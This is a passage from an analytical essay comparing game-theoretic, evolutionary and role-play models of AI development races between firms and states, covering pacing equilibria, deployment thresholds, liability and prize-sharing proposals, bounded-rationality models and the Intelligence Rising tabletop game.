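If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the future is worth 0.4 per unit of profit, and the same formula gives a total of 0.3699. Whether the slowdown is better or worse than racing therefore depends on what the rival does after catching up. The table repeats the calculation at a lower and a higher effective hazard.

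| Effective hazard | Leader races throughout | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | Leader slows, rival then paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.1 | 0.3226 | 0.3274 | 0.3699 |

At 0.3 the leader should race whatever its rival does, but at 1.1 it should slow down even if the rival never slows down in return, because a short period of safety is worth more than the lead.

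At 0.9, a leader that slows down loses about 1.5 percent if its rival doesn't respond and gains about 7 percent if it does. Each firm in the model knows the other's strategy, but a leader that was unsure whether its rival would respond would need only about 17 percent confidence that it would to make slowing down worthwhile. In the earlier Stag Hunt, a country needed at least 58 percent confidence to pause. The difference comes partly from the numbers used, but also from the leader's ability to resume racing after a failed attempt, which is probably the best argument for including time in the model.

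The model doesn't predict which equilibrium firms will reach when both exist. If each of two firms expects the other to race, both will race, because racing is the best response. Rationality alone cannot get them out of this equilibrium, so a public commitment or a regulator might change the outcome in the middle band even without changing anyone's payoffs.

### What moves the cutoffs, and what memory adds

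According to Fudenberg and Koh, a higher hazard, faster safety progress and greater patience all favour pacing. Each change never reduces the range of cases in which pacing is an equilibrium, and never increases the range in which always racing is one. Faster safety progress has two opposing effects. It makes racing less dangerous, because racers are not as far above the threshold at any given time, but it also reduces how much growth a firm sacrifices by pacing. The second effect is larger if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold at a steady or slowing rate, as the model assumes. Patience matters because the worst hazards come late in a race, and a firm that discounts the future heavily gives them little weight.

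Even so, safety research that almost keeps up with full-speed development would not eliminate the racing equilibrium. If the hazard is proportional to distance and the profit and discount figures are those above, always racing is an equilibrium for hazard slopes up to about 7.5 when $g = 1/2$. That limit falls only to 4 as $g$ approaches 1.

If firms can also react to the past, they can use a grim trigger like the one in RAND's repeated game, with a permanent race as the punishment. This threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms level on the threshold can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each earns at least as much from it as from racing. With the profit formula used here, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so memory does not widen the conditions for permanent pacing. In RAND's game, by contrast, restraint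 in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the punishment.

Below the lower cutoff, no punishment can sustain pacing, because a level firm that races forever can guarantee itself $R$ whatever its rival does, and $R$ then exceeds the value of pacing. If firms also discount the future enough that $r + \lambda^{\text{eff}} > (\alpha^2+\beta^2)/(\alpha-\beta)$, perpetual racing is the only subgame perfect outcome from a level start on the threshold. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the left side would have to exceed 5, so the firms in the worked case are too patient for this stronger result to apply.

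Memory can raise firms' profits without making development safer. In part of the middle band, if the hazard is constant above the threshold and firms are patient enough, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium based on delayed reciprocity, in which firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Profit-maximising firms that learn to cooperate may therefore choose something more dangerous than pacing, so a government that wants safety can't assume that cooperation between firms will produce it.

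### Tan's race to deploy

Tan models a different decision. Two players, which Tan treats as sovereign states, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first deployment ends the game. The system is worth $V$ if it is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. That happens with probability $\pi$, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is misaligned, each player suffers a loss of $D$, which here stands for the cost of a catastrophe. Deployment costs $I$, and the player who comes second gets a share $S$ of the prize. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

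$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The term $(1-\pi)D$ appears in both lines. A player who asks whether it is better to lead or to follow subtracts one line from the other, and the catastrophe drops out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better once $V$ exceeds the preemption threshold

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi},$$

which doesn't contain $D$. A player with no rival would ask a different question, namely whether deployment is worth more than nothing. The answer is yes only above what Tan calls the survival threshold,

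$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

The "suicide region" lies between these two thresholds, where each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A planner who added up both players' payoffs would wait even longer, because the two players together lose $2D$ in a catastrophe.

For example, let $I = 8$, $\pi = 0.8$ and $S = 0$, so the winner takes everything.

| Cost of catastrophe $D$ | Players deploy above | Deployer breaks even at | Both players together break even at |
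|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

At $V = 20$ and $D = 100$, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead. If $D$ is 1,000, they expect −192 and −200. The advantage of leading is 8 in both cases, so in the basic model a larger catastrophe leaves the players' behaviour unchanged but makes its expected outcome worse. Tan's claim that the suicide region widens as $D$ grows is therefore correct, but it is easy to misread as saying that a larger catastrophe makes players race harder.

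Greater danger speeds up deployment in an extension that Tan calls the Saviour's Trap. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it also expects leading to reduce the risk of ruin, and this benefit grows with $D$. Suppose a player puts its own chance of alignment at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent. With $D = 100$, it deploys once $V$ exceeds 3.75 instead of 10. With $D = 1{,}000$, it would deploy even a system of no commercial value to get ahead of its rival. Both players deploy sooner if each thinks its own system is the safer one, even though at least one of them must be mistaken.

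The contrast with nuclear weapons is central to Tan's argument. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant it is to attack. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody, because the rival deploys instead. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument, attributes the race to states regarding certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formal result doesn't need that premise. In the equations, a follower whose rival succeeds gets nothing, which is no worse than extinction, and the players still race because the shared risk cancels out.

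### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a private liability that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system. It doesn't cancel because it appears in the leader's payoff but not in the follower's. In a winner-takes-all race, a liability of $2D$ raises the preemption threshold to the planner's level because it equals the combined harm to both players. In the example with $D = 100$, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 10 to 60. A liability of 50 would still help, raising it to 22.5.

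A fine that falls due after extinction deters no one, so Tan wants players to post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the harm of a global catastrophe, and regards the scheme as most effective for disasters that people would survive. But the formula charges the liability only when the system turns out to be misaligned. If a player forfeited the money for any uncertified deployment, as the text proposes, the required sum in the example would be 40 rather than 200. Even with liability, a player may still deploy at an expected loss. At the new threshold of 60, the deployer expects to lose 20, counting the liability, but deploys because following would be equally bad. The two players' combined gains, however, now cover the harm.

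The other proposal is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, a binding promise to redistribute the profits of advanced AI. The preemption threshold rises with the follower's share and becomes infinite at an equal split, since nobody would then pay $I$ to come first. To match the planner's threshold, the share must be

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}.$$

In the example this is 42 percent when $D = 100$ and 49 percent when $D = 1{,}000$. Sharing addresses the motive for racing more directly than liability does, and it doesn't require an impossibly large sum of money in advance. But it is hard to enforce. Tan assumes the winner would dominate its rival in every domain, and a winner that powerful could keep the whole prize regardless of any agreement it had signed.

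### Does greater danger restrain a race?

The two models give opposite forecasts for a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that humanity survives. Tan predicts that such an accident would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to adopt measures such as liability or prize-sharing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the accident raised the effective hazard that firms perceive from 0.3 to 1.1, always racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

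Part of the conflict is about words, since Tan varies the size of a catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh hold its consequences fixed and vary its probability. A higher probability of catastrophe does delay deployment in Tan's model, because a system that is less likely to work is worth less. If $\pi$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the preemption threshold doubles from 10 to 20. But this would happen even if $D$ were zero, so the players are still not responding to the harm itself.

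A deeper difference between the models is whether a player lowers the risk by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows to speed $g$ at the threshold removes all risk until its rival catches up. In Tan's, a player that holds back faces the same risk, because the rival still deploys at the same moment with the same chance of alignment. The same is true in RAND's table when the rival accelerates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that firms in a crowded market race for a prize with a negative expected value.

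One extra parameter in Tan's model shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that if a player holds back, the rival deploys with probability $\rho$, and otherwise nobody deploys, which is worth 0 to both. With $S = 0$, a player then deploys only if $V$ exceeds

$$\frac{I + (1-\rho)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If $\rho = 1$, the rival is certain to deploy, the cost of catastrophe cancels out exactly, and this is Tan's preemption threshold. If $\rho = 0$, it is the survival threshold. The cost of catastrophe matters whenever $\rho$ is below 1. With $\rho = 0.9$, the threshold is 12.5 when $D = 100$ and 35 when $D = 1{,}000$, so even a 10 percent chance that restraint will keep the system off the market is enough for a large catastrophe to deter deployment over a wide range.

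Even if the rival would deploy only a little later, that delay has value in Tan's own model, because the chance of misalignment shrinks exponentially with research time. If four years of work have brought that chance down to 20 percent, a fifth year would bring it to about 13 percent. A player who compares leading now with following now leaves out this benefit.

The cancellation can also occur in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that is behind, or level with a rival that will race regardless, cannot lower the hazard, because the other firm's capability determines it, so its best reply is to race however high the danger. High danger rules out the racing equilibrium only because a Markov perfect equilibrium must hold from every state, including those where one firm is ahead and its restraint does reduce the risk. If both firms started level and each was irrevocably committed to racing, neither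 would gain by slowing down, and Fudenberg and Koh's rational firms would behave just as Tan's do.

The results also conflict because the models differ on reversibility. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pause today and resume tomorrow, so it loses little by trying restraint. In Tan's model, deployment is final and the winner takes nearly everything, so a player that lets its rival go first has lost. Each player can therefore reasonably expect the other to deploy at the first opportunity, which produces the certainty behind the cancellation. But irreversibility alone does not make danger irrelevant. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and still finds that at high risk each firm prefers to stop if its rival does.

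RAND's model allows mutual restraint when the danger is great enough. Tan says the two models disagree because RAND's players have not yet begun to race and Tan's have. The distance to the finish may matter more. Tan accepts that a player that was sure its rival could not deploy for a long time would go back to weighing the catastrophe against the prize. So early in a race, Tan's players can show the caution that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Near the end, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that profits respond smoothly to a lead becomes harder to defend if a small lead could bring permanent dominance. Tan cites the faster pace of US and Chinese development in 2024 and 2025, amid warnings about extinction, as consistent with the suicide region. That faster pace is equally consistent with the racing equilibrium in the middle band, or with leaders who didn't believe the warnings.

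*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state in second place is weak, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the second state is close behind, it uses the technology despite the danger, as a gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up.

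They also find that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may achieve less than expected or even backfire, because states become more willing to use them. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar implication. In their worked case, suppose researchers made systems above the safety threshold less dangerous, cutting the effective hazard from 1.1 to 0.4. Permanent pacing, which carries no risk, would no longer be an equilibrium, and firms that raced instead would eventually face a disaster. Research that advanced the threshold faster would have the opposite effect. With a constant hazard of 0.4, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing when $g$ is 0.5, but they can when $g$ is 0.7.

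## The case for players who err, imitate and learn

Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't predict whether two firms will race or pace when both are equilibria. Some theorists think this depends on how people actually make decisions. Players who have faced similar situations many times tend to learn to play an equilibrium, as Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri point out in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (2012), a survey of the evidence. But nobody has been through a race to superintelligence before, so laboratories and governments would have to reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone, each trusting that its rivals were reasoning in the same way.

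Imperfect players may make errors, think only a few steps ahead, or copy whoever seems to be doing well. In the Stag Hunt from the payoff-matrix example, each of these tends to produce a race, although both countries would be better off if both paused.

### Costlier errors are rarer

In quantal response models, players usually choose the option with the higher expected payoff but sometimes choose a worse one, and the more an error would cost, the less often they make it. The most common version is the logit rule. If racing is worth $x$ more than pausing, a player races with probability

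$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda x}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the player's precision. At a precision of zero the player tosses a coin, and at very high precision it almost never errs. At 0.5, it chooses the worse option 38 percent of the time if the mistake costs 1, but less than 1 percent of the time if the mistake costs 10.

McKelvey and Palfrey based an equilibrium on this idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). Players in a quantal response equilibrium make mistakes, but they also allow for each other's mistakes, because each has correct beliefs about how often the other will choose each option.

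In the Stag Hunt, each country gets 0 if both pause and −18 if both race. If only one races, it gets −5 and the other gets −25. Suppose the rival races with probability $q$. Racing is then worth $-5-13q$ on average and pausing is worth $-25q$, so racing beats pausing by $12q-5$. In equilibrium, both countries race with the same probability, which must satisfy

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(12q-5)}}.$$

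| Precision | Probability of racing | Expected payoff for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −12.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | −12.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | −16.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | −17.8 |

Against a rival that tosses a coin, racing is better by 1, so a country that is slightly more precise than a coin-tosser races slightly more than half the time. This gives its rival a stronger reason to race, which strengthens its own. As the countries become more precise, they move steadily towards mutual racing. They also become worse off, because each country's better decisions harm the other.

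Above a precision of about 0.53, two more equilibria appear. At a precision of 1, for example, each country races 99.9 percent, 37 percent or 0.7 percent of the time, depending on the equilibrium. So precise players can sustain a pause if they already expect one from each other, as in the ordinary Stag Hunt. Players who start out nearly random and gradually improve are unlikely to reach that pause. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit rule singles out one Nash equilibrium in almost every game as errors disappear. The usual way to find it is to start from random play and follow the equilibrium as precision rises, which the software package Gambit can do. In this Stag Hunt, that path ends in mutual racing.

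The path's direction depends on which option is better against a coin-tosser. Game theorists call that option risk-dominant. In the payoff matrix with advantage $a$, loss $L$ and a probability $p_2$ of disaster when both race, racing is risk-dominant if

$$p_2 < \frac{2a}{L},$$

which is 20 percent for the numbers used here. If $p_2$ is always three percentage points above $p_1$, the danger when one country races alone, then the game becomes a Stag Hunt when $p_1$ passes 10 percent. But players who begin almost at random drift towards pausing only when $p_1$ passes 17 percent. Between those two values, an agreement to pause would be stable once in place, but imperfect players would probably not find their way to it.

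This method has had some success with human players. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), describe an experiment in which two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sold one unit and the other sold a fraction of a unit, both at the lower price. Because a seller always gains by slightly undercutting its rival, the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever the fraction. Prices averaged just under 70 when the fraction was one-fifth and 121 when it was four-fifths. A logit equilibrium gave averages of 78 and 128, using a precision estimated from a different experiment. The errors reinforced each other, because each seller's high prices made high prices more attractive to the other. Racing by one country likewise makes racing more attractive to the other in the Stag Hunt, although the sellers profited from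 the feedback.

A precision of 0.1 or 0.5 isn't an estimate for any real government. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a value that works in one experiment to work in another with different subjects. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) uses 93,460 decisions in matrix games and includes models in which a neural network estimates the amount of noise separately for each payoff table. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok make a broader criticism in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007), which is that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour without further assumptions.

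### Thinking a few steps ahead

To find a quantal response equilibrium, players who are supposed to be fallible have to work out a self-consistent pattern of errors. Crawford and colleagues consider this harder than ordinary equilibrium reasoning and prefer level-k models, in which players think only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player assumes that its rival chooses at random, and picks the best reply to that. A level-2 player assumes that its rival is at level 1, and so on. The random player at level 0 may exist only in the level-1 player's imagination.

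In one guessing game, more than 7,500 newspaper readers tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale up to 100. In equilibrium everyone picks the lowest number, but few readers did. Many guesses clustered near 33, 22 and 15. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should choose 33, someone who expects others to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on. In most studies that Crawford and colleagues review, people think one to three steps ahead. They suspect that people stop there mainly from doubt that others will go further, though they say the evidence isn't conclusive. If they are right, a government with excellent analysts may still behave like a level-1 or level-2 player because it has a low opinion of its rival's analysts.

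In the Stag Hunt, a level-1 country races because it assumes its rival is equally likely to race or not. A level-2 country expects its rival to race, so it races too, and so does every country at a higher level. This agrees with a general result that Crawford and colleagues report for the simplest Stag Hunts, in which level-k players always choose the risk-dominant option. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, level-k players race just as rational ones do.

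The result is different in Chicken, where racing beats pausing by $5-8q$ if $p_1$ is 5 percent and $p_2$ is 18 percent. A level-1 country races, a level-2 country pauses to avoid a collision, a level-3 country races because it expects its rival to pause, and higher levels continue to alternate. If half of all countries are at odd levels, a randomly chosen pair will both race 25 percent of the time. In the Nash equilibrium where both countries follow the same strategy, each races with probability 0.625, so both race 39 percent of the time. Limited reasoning reduces the number of collisions because some players pause when they consider their rival naive. However, two governments that each regard the other as unpredictable are certain to both race.

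A model can include both errors and limited foresight. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) tested how well several of these models predicted choices not used to fit them. It recommends a model in which players differ in how far ahead they think and make errors less often when those errors would reduce their payoff more.

### Copying whoever does well

Evolutionary game theory assumes even less reasoning. It considers a population of players who meet in contests and sometimes change strategy by copying others. A common assumption is the Fermi rule. Player B compares its payoff, $f_B$, with the payoff of another player, $f_A$, and copies A's strategy with probability

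$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_A-f_B)}}.$$

The intensity of selection, $\beta$, works like precision in the logit rule. If $\beta = 0.1$ and A earns 10 more than B, B copies A 73 percent of the time. If A earns 10 less, B still copies it 27 percent of the time. B can follow this rule without knowing the payoff matrix or forming beliefs about anyone, because it only has to see how much A earns.

Suppose a large population plays the Stag Hunt in pairs, and a share $q$ of the players race. Racers earn $12q-5$ more than pausers on average, so racing spreads when more than 42 percent of players race and dies out when fewer do. Players also occasionally try a strategy that they haven't copied from anyone, and a run of these experiments can push the population across the 42 percent mark. If everyone is pausing, 42 percent of players have to switch before racing takes hold, but if everyone is racing,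 58 percent have to switch before pausing does. Races are therefore harder to end than to start, and over a long period the population spends most of its time racing.

In a large population, the risk-dominant of two strategies is more likely to take over from the other at any positive intensity of selection, and a higher intensity increases this advantage. Strategy X is risk-dominant over strategy Y if X's payoffs against X and against Y add up to more than Y's. Racing's payoffs add up to −23 and pausing's to −25, so racing is risk-dominant.

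### A race between imitators

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts criticised an earlier model of the AI race because its teams couldn't adapt their strategies over time. They also noted that teams may overestimate or underestimate the risk of disaster, and proposed using evolutionary models to study how a race develops. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) then built such a model in *To regulate or not*.

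In their model, two developers compete for supremacy in some domain of AI, which takes $W$ rounds of safe development. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost of $c$, or unsafely, which is free and $s$ times as fast. The developers split an income of $b$ per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize, $B$, which they share if they finish together. In each round, an unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing from that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability $p_r$ if it is always unsafe and proportionally less if it is unsafe only some of the time.

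The population contains developers who are always safe, developers who are always unsafe, and conditionally safe developers, who start safely and then copy their rival's previous move. Developers compare their average payoffs per round and imitate each other by the Fermi rule.

Han and colleagues reach different conclusions for near and distant supremacy. If supremacy is near, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. In their main example, $B$ is 10,000, $b$ is 4 and $W$ is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with an income of 4. Suppose $s = 1.5$ and $p_r = 60$ percent. Two safe developers each get half the prize. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the normal time, which is worth 1.5 prizes over a race of normal length, but it has only a 40 percent chance of keeping its winnings. The approximate payoffs, in units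 of $B/W$, are as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but changing the risk changes the game. Developers are better off if all are safe, rather than all unsafe, when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s},$$

but safe development takes over through imitation only when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

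For $s = 1.5$, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and developers earn more from it than from safe development. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads and is also better for them. In between, developers would prefer that everyone develop safely, but imitation spreads unsafe development instead. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulators should enforce safety there.

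Part of the dilemma zone comes from how the players learn. Once $p_r$ passes 67 percent, an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns less than half the prize, so universal safety is a Nash equilibrium and the game is a Stag Hunt. Rational developers who trusted each other could therefore stay safe between 67 and 78 percent, but imitators in that range still drift into unsafe development.

More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent while the lower one stays at 33. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

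Conditionally safe developers make little difference when supremacy is near. An unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round, and because nobody catches up in this model, retaliation comes too late to win the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader could slow down and let its rival catch up.

Copying a rival's last move also works badly if players make mistakes. Suppose two conditionally safe developers are both working safely and one has an accidental lapse. Its rival copies the lapse in the next round, the first developer copies that in the round after, and they keep alternating until another accident interrupts the cycle. A grim trigger is even less forgiving, because a single lapse ends cooperation for good. If each of two players has a 2 percent chance of a lapse in any round, their cooperation will last about 25 rounds on average. *Modelling and Influencing the AI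 Bidding War* raises this problem and suggests studying apology and forgiveness as remedies.

### When supremacy is far away

If a race takes a million rounds, the same prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, and developers care mainly about current income. Speed then matters less than the chance of being found out. Suppose safe work costs 1, unsafe developers have a 60 percent chance of being found out in each round, and there is no risk of disaster.

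| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.96 | 1.28 |

A safe developer does well against an unsafe one because it collects the whole market whenever others discover that its rival is unsafe. A developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones because neither pays for precautions. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which safety is the selfish choice. Even when unsafe work risks disaster, developers as a group earn more from it as long as the risk, $p_r$, is below about 22 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less.

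That advice depends heavily on the model's measure of welfare, which is the developers' average payoff. This leaves out the public, and a developer can lose no more in a disaster than it has earned. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster reduces a safe rival's payoff. Their conclusions didn't change when supremacy was near. When it was distant, unsafe development became more common, which they count as a gain in welfare. But this version still leaves out harm to the public and limits a developer's loss to its earnings. The advice may suit a race in which the danger is a failed product, but the model gives no grounds for applying it to a race that might kill people.

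A second case for encouraging risk seems to come from an inconsistency. Han and colleagues find that, when there is no chance of discovery, conditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones once $p_r$ passes 25 percent, although developers as a group would do better with unsafe work up to 50 percent. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round but the first, so it should face nearly the same risk of disaster as its rival. The payoff formula leaves this risk out. Including it raises the 25 percent threshold to 50 percent, the same as the threshold for the group.

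### Players with unequal connections

In Han and colleagues' model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). They placed up to about 1,000 players on networks where each player competes with and copies only its neighbours. To keep the model simple, they included only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies.

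A regular grid, where everyone has four or eight neighbours, changed the results very little. In scale-free networks, most players have a few links and a small number, called hubs, have very many. These networks made unsafe development much less common when supremacy was near, and they shrank the dilemma zone without eliminating it. The drop in unsafe development was greater when players' neighbours also tended to be linked to each other.

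The payoffs above may explain why hubs tended to be safe in these races. When $p_r$ is 60 percent, an unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns 24, more than any of them, so they copy it. Once they all have, it earns only 12. A safe hub of the same size whose neighbours copy it earns 20 and keeps earning it. This explanation holds only if hubs earn more in total because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results were nearly the same as in a population without hubs.

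They then made some players always develop safely, starting with the most connected. In the dilemma zone, unsafe development fell sharply once the hubs were developing safely. Where unsafe development was better for the group, the same intervention reduced it more gradually. They conclude that a regulator unsure of the level of risk could do a lot of good and little harm by focusing on a few well-connected developers.

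The case is weaker when supremacy is distant. Hubs then favour unsafe development even where safety would be better for the group. Making the largest hub, one player in a thousand, permanently safe was enough to make everyone safe in most runs, including in cases where the group would have earned more by taking risks.

It is unclear what these networks represent at the frontier of AI, where only a handful of companies compete. Cimpeanu and colleagues have in mind firms that compete in many markets at once, which fairly describes some large technology companies. But such a company may not face a separate race, with its own prize, in each market. If it competes with many rivals for one large prize, the five-developer version of Han and colleagues' model may be a better guide, and that version gives a larger dilemma zone.

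### Would a well-staffed laboratory copy its rivals?

Leading AI companies employ economists and strategists, and governments have intelligence services. Neither the companies nor the governments seem likely to pick a rival at random, compare results and copy it with a probability given by a formula.

Defenders of these models can reply that the formula describes a tendency, and that the main results don't depend on how strong the tendency is. Risk dominance determines the direction of change whether players copy success almost every time or only slightly more often than failure. Errors in a model also needn't reflect stupidity, since, as Goeree and colleagues point out, apparent noise may come from influences an observer can't see. A government that responds sensibly to a leadership contest or a budget dispute will still look erratic to its rival, and the rival will have to plan for that.

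Expert advice doesn't guarantee equilibrium play either. Crawford and colleagues note that even when the stakes are high and players hire consultants, each player must also know that all the others will follow equilibrium logic. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* cites evidence that even professional game theorists don't always play the Nash equilibrium. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass the pot to the other player. In equilibrium, the first player takes it immediately. Goeree and colleagues report that players take the pot earlier when it could reach thousands of dollars, but most still don't take it at the first opportunity.

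Evidence from real companies is mixed. Crawford and colleagues describe a study by Goldfarb and Yang of managers at 2,233 internet providers who were deciding in 1997 whether to offer faster modems. A model in which managers reason to different depths fitted their choices no better than an equilibrium model with random errors. Goldfarb and Xiao studied firms entering local telephone markets after the United States opened them to competition in 1996. A model with limited reasoning fitted the 1998 choices much better than the equilibrium model, but the 2002 choices only slightly better. Managers seem to have come closer to equilibrium as they gained experience, or perhaps the less sophisticated firms had failed. Either way, the equilibrium model did worst when the market was new, as the market for superintelligence would be.

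That argument supports quantal response and level-k models, which can describe a first encounter with an unfamiliar situation. It supports evolutionary models less, because their players need someone to imitate. In Han and colleagues' model, developers compare payoffs averaged over entire races, and the population settles down only after many races. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent advantage, nobody will get to copy the winner's strategy in the next race. Developers can still copy each other's individual decisions during a race, for example by shortening safety tests after a rival does so and gains customers, but they do this before anyone knows how the race will end. Han and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that general AI would probably require solving several problems, each with its own race. A series of smaller races would give developers more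 to learn from, though the lessons might be wrong for the last race if its dangers were much greater.

Other researchers want evolutionary models to include more of the social context of AI development. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes everything and neglect this context. Joint safety testing and agreements to share profits, for instance, could make cooperation worthwhile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* widens the range of strategies by adding developers who start unsafely and then respond to their rival's last move. Its model matches human play best when imitation is weak and random experimentation is common. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models told to play a similar race don't follow the evolutionary predictions.

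## The case for role-playing games and simulations

A developer in Han and colleagues' model can work safely or unsafely. It can't steal a rival's research, bribe its staff or persuade a government to cut off its supply of chips. Designers of role-playing games argue that moves like these could decide a real race, and that because no modeller can list them all in advance, people should play the race out.

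*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) uses Edward Parson's three criteria for when role-play suits a problem. An AI race meets all three, because its outcome depends on several decision-makers who affect each other, their options are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together.

Avin and colleagues also cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both forecast badly when asked only to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately. The researchers could check this only because they knew what the real parties had decided, and nobody can yet run the same check on a race to superintelligence.

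### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. According to *Intelligence Rising*, an introduction from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well" inspired the game. A game usually has 8 to 12 players and lasts about four hours. The players form four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each turn represents two years.

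The four teams negotiate at the start of each turn. Each team then chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players invent, and divides its research capacity among projects. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator decides the results. A team can keep an action or research project secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately.

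Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances make others possible. The tree has two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and one for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The fourth and highest level leads to radically transformative AI. New products also create "concerns", such as misinformation, which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them.

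Each team has a budget and a stock of soft power, hard power and cyber power. The facilitator uses these, often with a roll of the dice, to decide whether an action succeeds. If the US government tries to nationalise a company, for example, it may have to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress.

A team that deploys radically transformative AI must roll dice to determine whether the system is safe. Often more than one team deploys in the final turn, each with a separate roll, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If, for illustration, each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80 percent with one deployment but only 51 percent with three. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* excluded this danger by assumption.

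### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence is what the three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, remembered of almost 200 hours of play. After 17 of the games, the facilitators filled in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence.

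Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators separately listed what policymakers should know, what behaviour kept recurring and how their views had changed. They then met, sorted their answers into clusters on a virtual board and named each cluster. The answers about recurring behaviour formed twelve clusters.

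In most games, teams were deceptive, presenting themselves as honest in public while using underhand tactics in private. A company might sign a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research was complete, then keep advancing it in secret. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did.

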